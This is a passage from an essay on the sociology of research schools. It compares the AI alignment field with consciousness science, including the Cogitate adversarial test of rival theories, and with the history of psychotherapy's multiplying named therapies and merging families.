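On the second question, 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that tracked how long the image lasted. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the pair of responses that global workspace theory predicts. Insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain this failure, because the same method found such pairs elsewhere in the brain. The worst result for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchronization, although only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the theory predicted it.

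Neither school conceded. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of global workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. In February 2026, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues) set out a further test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Its coauthors include Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who support integrated information theory, and Lionel Naccache, who supports global workspace theory.

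The consortium had anticipated this. It could test where in the brain each theory places consciousness, but not the theory's central mathematical or computational idea, so supporters can change the location and keep the idea. The results may still change what the schools teach. Supporters of global workspace theory now have to explain whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything we experience or only abstract features, such as the fact that an image is a face. It is too early to know whether the results will affect recruitment. A better time to check would be in ten years, when today's doctoral students have chosen a side or lost interest.

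### Psychotherapy: from 36 names to several hundred

Psychotherapy has a longer record of counts. Robert Harper described 36 systems in 1959, and Morris Parloff found slightly over a hundred in the 1970s. *The Psychotherapy Guidebook*, first published in 1980, describes more than 250. *An interview with Irismar Reis de Oliveira* cites Alan Kazdin's later count of 551, and in 2006 Sol Garfield put the number above 1,000.

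These figures don't form a consistent series. *Integrative Psychotherapy Works* (Zarbo, Tasca and colleagues, 2016) gives over 400, ten years after Garfield's 1,000. *Psychotherapy Status Report* says that at least 50 therapies have been named since the 1970s. The counts must have used different criteria for a separate entry, since therapies can't have disappeared and returned in such numbers. The long-term increase is still probably real, because even the more cautious recent totals are more than ten times Harper's.

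Textbooks group all these therapies into a few families. *Short-term versus long-term psychotherapy for adult psychiatric disorders* gives four:

- psychodynamic therapies, which descend from Freud and look for unconscious conflicts
- cognitive and behavioural therapies, which try to change patterns of thought and habits
- humanistic therapies, which rely on the client's own capacity to grow
- systemic therapies, which treat problems as part of a family or other group

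*Dialectical Thinking* lists five families, because it counts cognitive and behavioural therapy separately. The families began as independent communities with their own assumptions, and their members took little interest in whether those assumptions were compatible. The families are much closer to schools in Collins's sense than the individual therapies are. Psychoanalysis has recruited successors since the 1890s, which is about four generations as Collins counts them.

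### What keeps the names multiplying

*Dialectical Thinking* attributes the proliferation to new variations within families and new combinations across them. If therapists could use five approaches alone or in any combination, they would have 31 therapies. Adapting each one to 15 disorders would produce 465 therapies without any new premises. Real therapies don't arise this systematically, but the example shows how easily five approaches could produce a list of about the right length.

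Therapists often adapt their methods to particular disorders. Psychodynamic therapists developed two separate treatments for borderline personality disorder, one that lasts 18 months and one that can last three years. *Placebo Groups in Research on the Effectiveness of ABA Therapeutic Techniques* cites a count of at least 111 treatments for autism in children. Funding rules may have encouraged this specialization. In the 1980s, committees at the American National Institute of Mental Health stopped considering proposals to study a therapy unless they included a randomized trial, a written manual and an official diagnosis. A team that has written a manual for one diagnosis has most of what it needs for a named therapy.

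A name also helps the people who teach a therapy sell workshops and certificates. Their students tend to prefer the method they learned and pass it on.

Therapies rarely drop off the list. Many comparisons have found that different therapies work about equally well. Psychologists call this the Dodo Bird verdict, after the character in *Alice in Wonderland* who announces that everybody has won and all must have prizes. *Placebo Groups* objects that asking whether psychotherapy works in general is like asking whether medicines work in general, and that only some of the autism treatments have empirical support. But if two therapies for the same disorder do equally well, a trial comparing them gives nobody a reason to abandon either.

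### Are the families merging?

At least two schools of psychotherapy have merged. Behavioural therapists originally focused on observable behaviour, and cognitive therapists on thoughts. According to *Psychotherapy in historical perspective*, the two approaches joined to form cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which later combined with other traditions, including mindfulness, in a "third wave".

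Published research reflects this. A search of article titles for the names of 30 therapies found ten articles on CBT from the 1970s and 4,076 from the 2010s. The table gives the effective number of therapies and of families among the ten most published therapies in each decade. It counts mindfulness and other third-wave therapies as cognitive-behavioural.

| | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on the ten therapies | 1,318 | 10,777 |
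| Effective number of therapies | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Effective number of families | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Cognitive and behavioural share | 44% | 68% |

Research thus spread over more therapies but concentrated in fewer families. Someone who counted only the names of therapies would have concluded that the field was fragmenting. The effective number of families still falls, to 2.6 in the 2010s, if mindfulness counts as a separate family.

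These are shares of articles, and therapists' own allegiances have changed less. In surveys of American psychologists, 31% called themselves eclectic or integrative in 1983, about a third in 1993, and 25% in 2013. The psychodynamic share was 28% in 1983 and 27% in 2013. If the families were merging, the integrative share should have risen.

More therapists combine methods than call themselves eclectic. Macmillan's *Major Approaches to Therapy* says as many as half combine methods, but in Macmillan's *Theoretical orientations of today's clinical psychologists* only 22% of clinical psychologists use the label. Even experts in integration often favor one school. *Psychotherapy Integration as Practiced by Experts* covers 24 of them, with an average of 32 years' experience. Most reported some influence from all four families, but almost three quarters said only one was important to them.

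*Verfahrenstreue, Eklektizismus oder Integration?*, a 2025 survey of 507 licensed therapists in Germany, found a similar mixture. Most called themselves integrative, usually meaning that they kept one approach and borrowed techniques from others, and most also identified with their own approach. Most behavioural therapists wanted training to cover several approaches, but most psychodynamic therapists did not. This fits poorly with Collins's rule that weak positions unite, because psychodynamic therapy has the smaller share of the research. But the German guidelines treat the approaches as distinct and do not provide for combining them, which gives the smaller school some protection.

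Families can also shrink without merging if they lose the places where they train successors. *The Narrowing of Theoretical Orientations in Clinical Psychology Doctoral Training* (Heatherington, Messer and colleagues, 2012) found that cognitive-behavioural teachers strongly predominated in the more science-focused American programmes. If this continues, the next generation of researchers will know the other families mainly from textbooks.

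### Where alignment differs

Neither field's list shrank, and the one large test designed to separate rival theories of consciousness ruled out neither of them. Two of the five families of psychotherapy merged, and together they came to dominate the research. Techniques moved between families much more easily than therapists did, as techniques do between alignment schools. Three differences between these fields and alignment limit what we can learn from them.

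The first is age. If psychotherapy began with Freud's early publications in 1893, it reached alignment's current age between 1903 and 1919, depending on when alignment began. Three of today's four families did not yet exist as schools of therapy, and an observer who saw Adler and Jung break with Freud in that period might have predicted a future of rival psychoanalysts. Alignment's most durable schools may not have formed yet either. Modern consciousness science is closer to alignment in age, at a little over thirty years old, so it is also too young to show which schools last.

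Alignment also depends on a few companies. A psychotherapist needs a room and some clients to practise a new method, and can keep practising it for decades after researchers lose interest. Many alignment researchers need a company's models, computing power or salary. A company can therefore end a team's work, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team, or make a technique standard practice without persuading its critics. This should make alignment agendas appear and vanish faster than therapies do. The nearest equivalent in psychotherapy is the funding rule of the 1980s, which favoured therapies that suited manuals and trials.

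Companies have less power over a school funded by donations. But if its donors lost interest, its researchers would have fewer other places to work than psychoanalysts do.

The third difference is that AI systems change quickly. Human brains and common mental disorders are much the same as they were in 1959, so an old experiment can still count for or against a theory. The Cogitate Consortium was already collecting data during the COVID-19 pandemic and published its main results in 2025. An equally slow test of AI models would have begun before ChatGPT and ended several generations of models later. Anyone who disliked the result could say it applied only to obsolete systems. Rapid change can also end an agenda that depends on one type of model, even if nobody has refuted the agenda.

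Alignment researchers could still copy the consortium's procedure. At the hypothetical foundation, the testers could predict that a safety method developed on one model will work on a much more capable one, and neutral staff could check the prediction. A failure would count against the testers, but the provers would probably dismiss a success on models too weak to be dangerous. The test could therefore damage only the testers' school, unless the provers first named a result that would change their minds.
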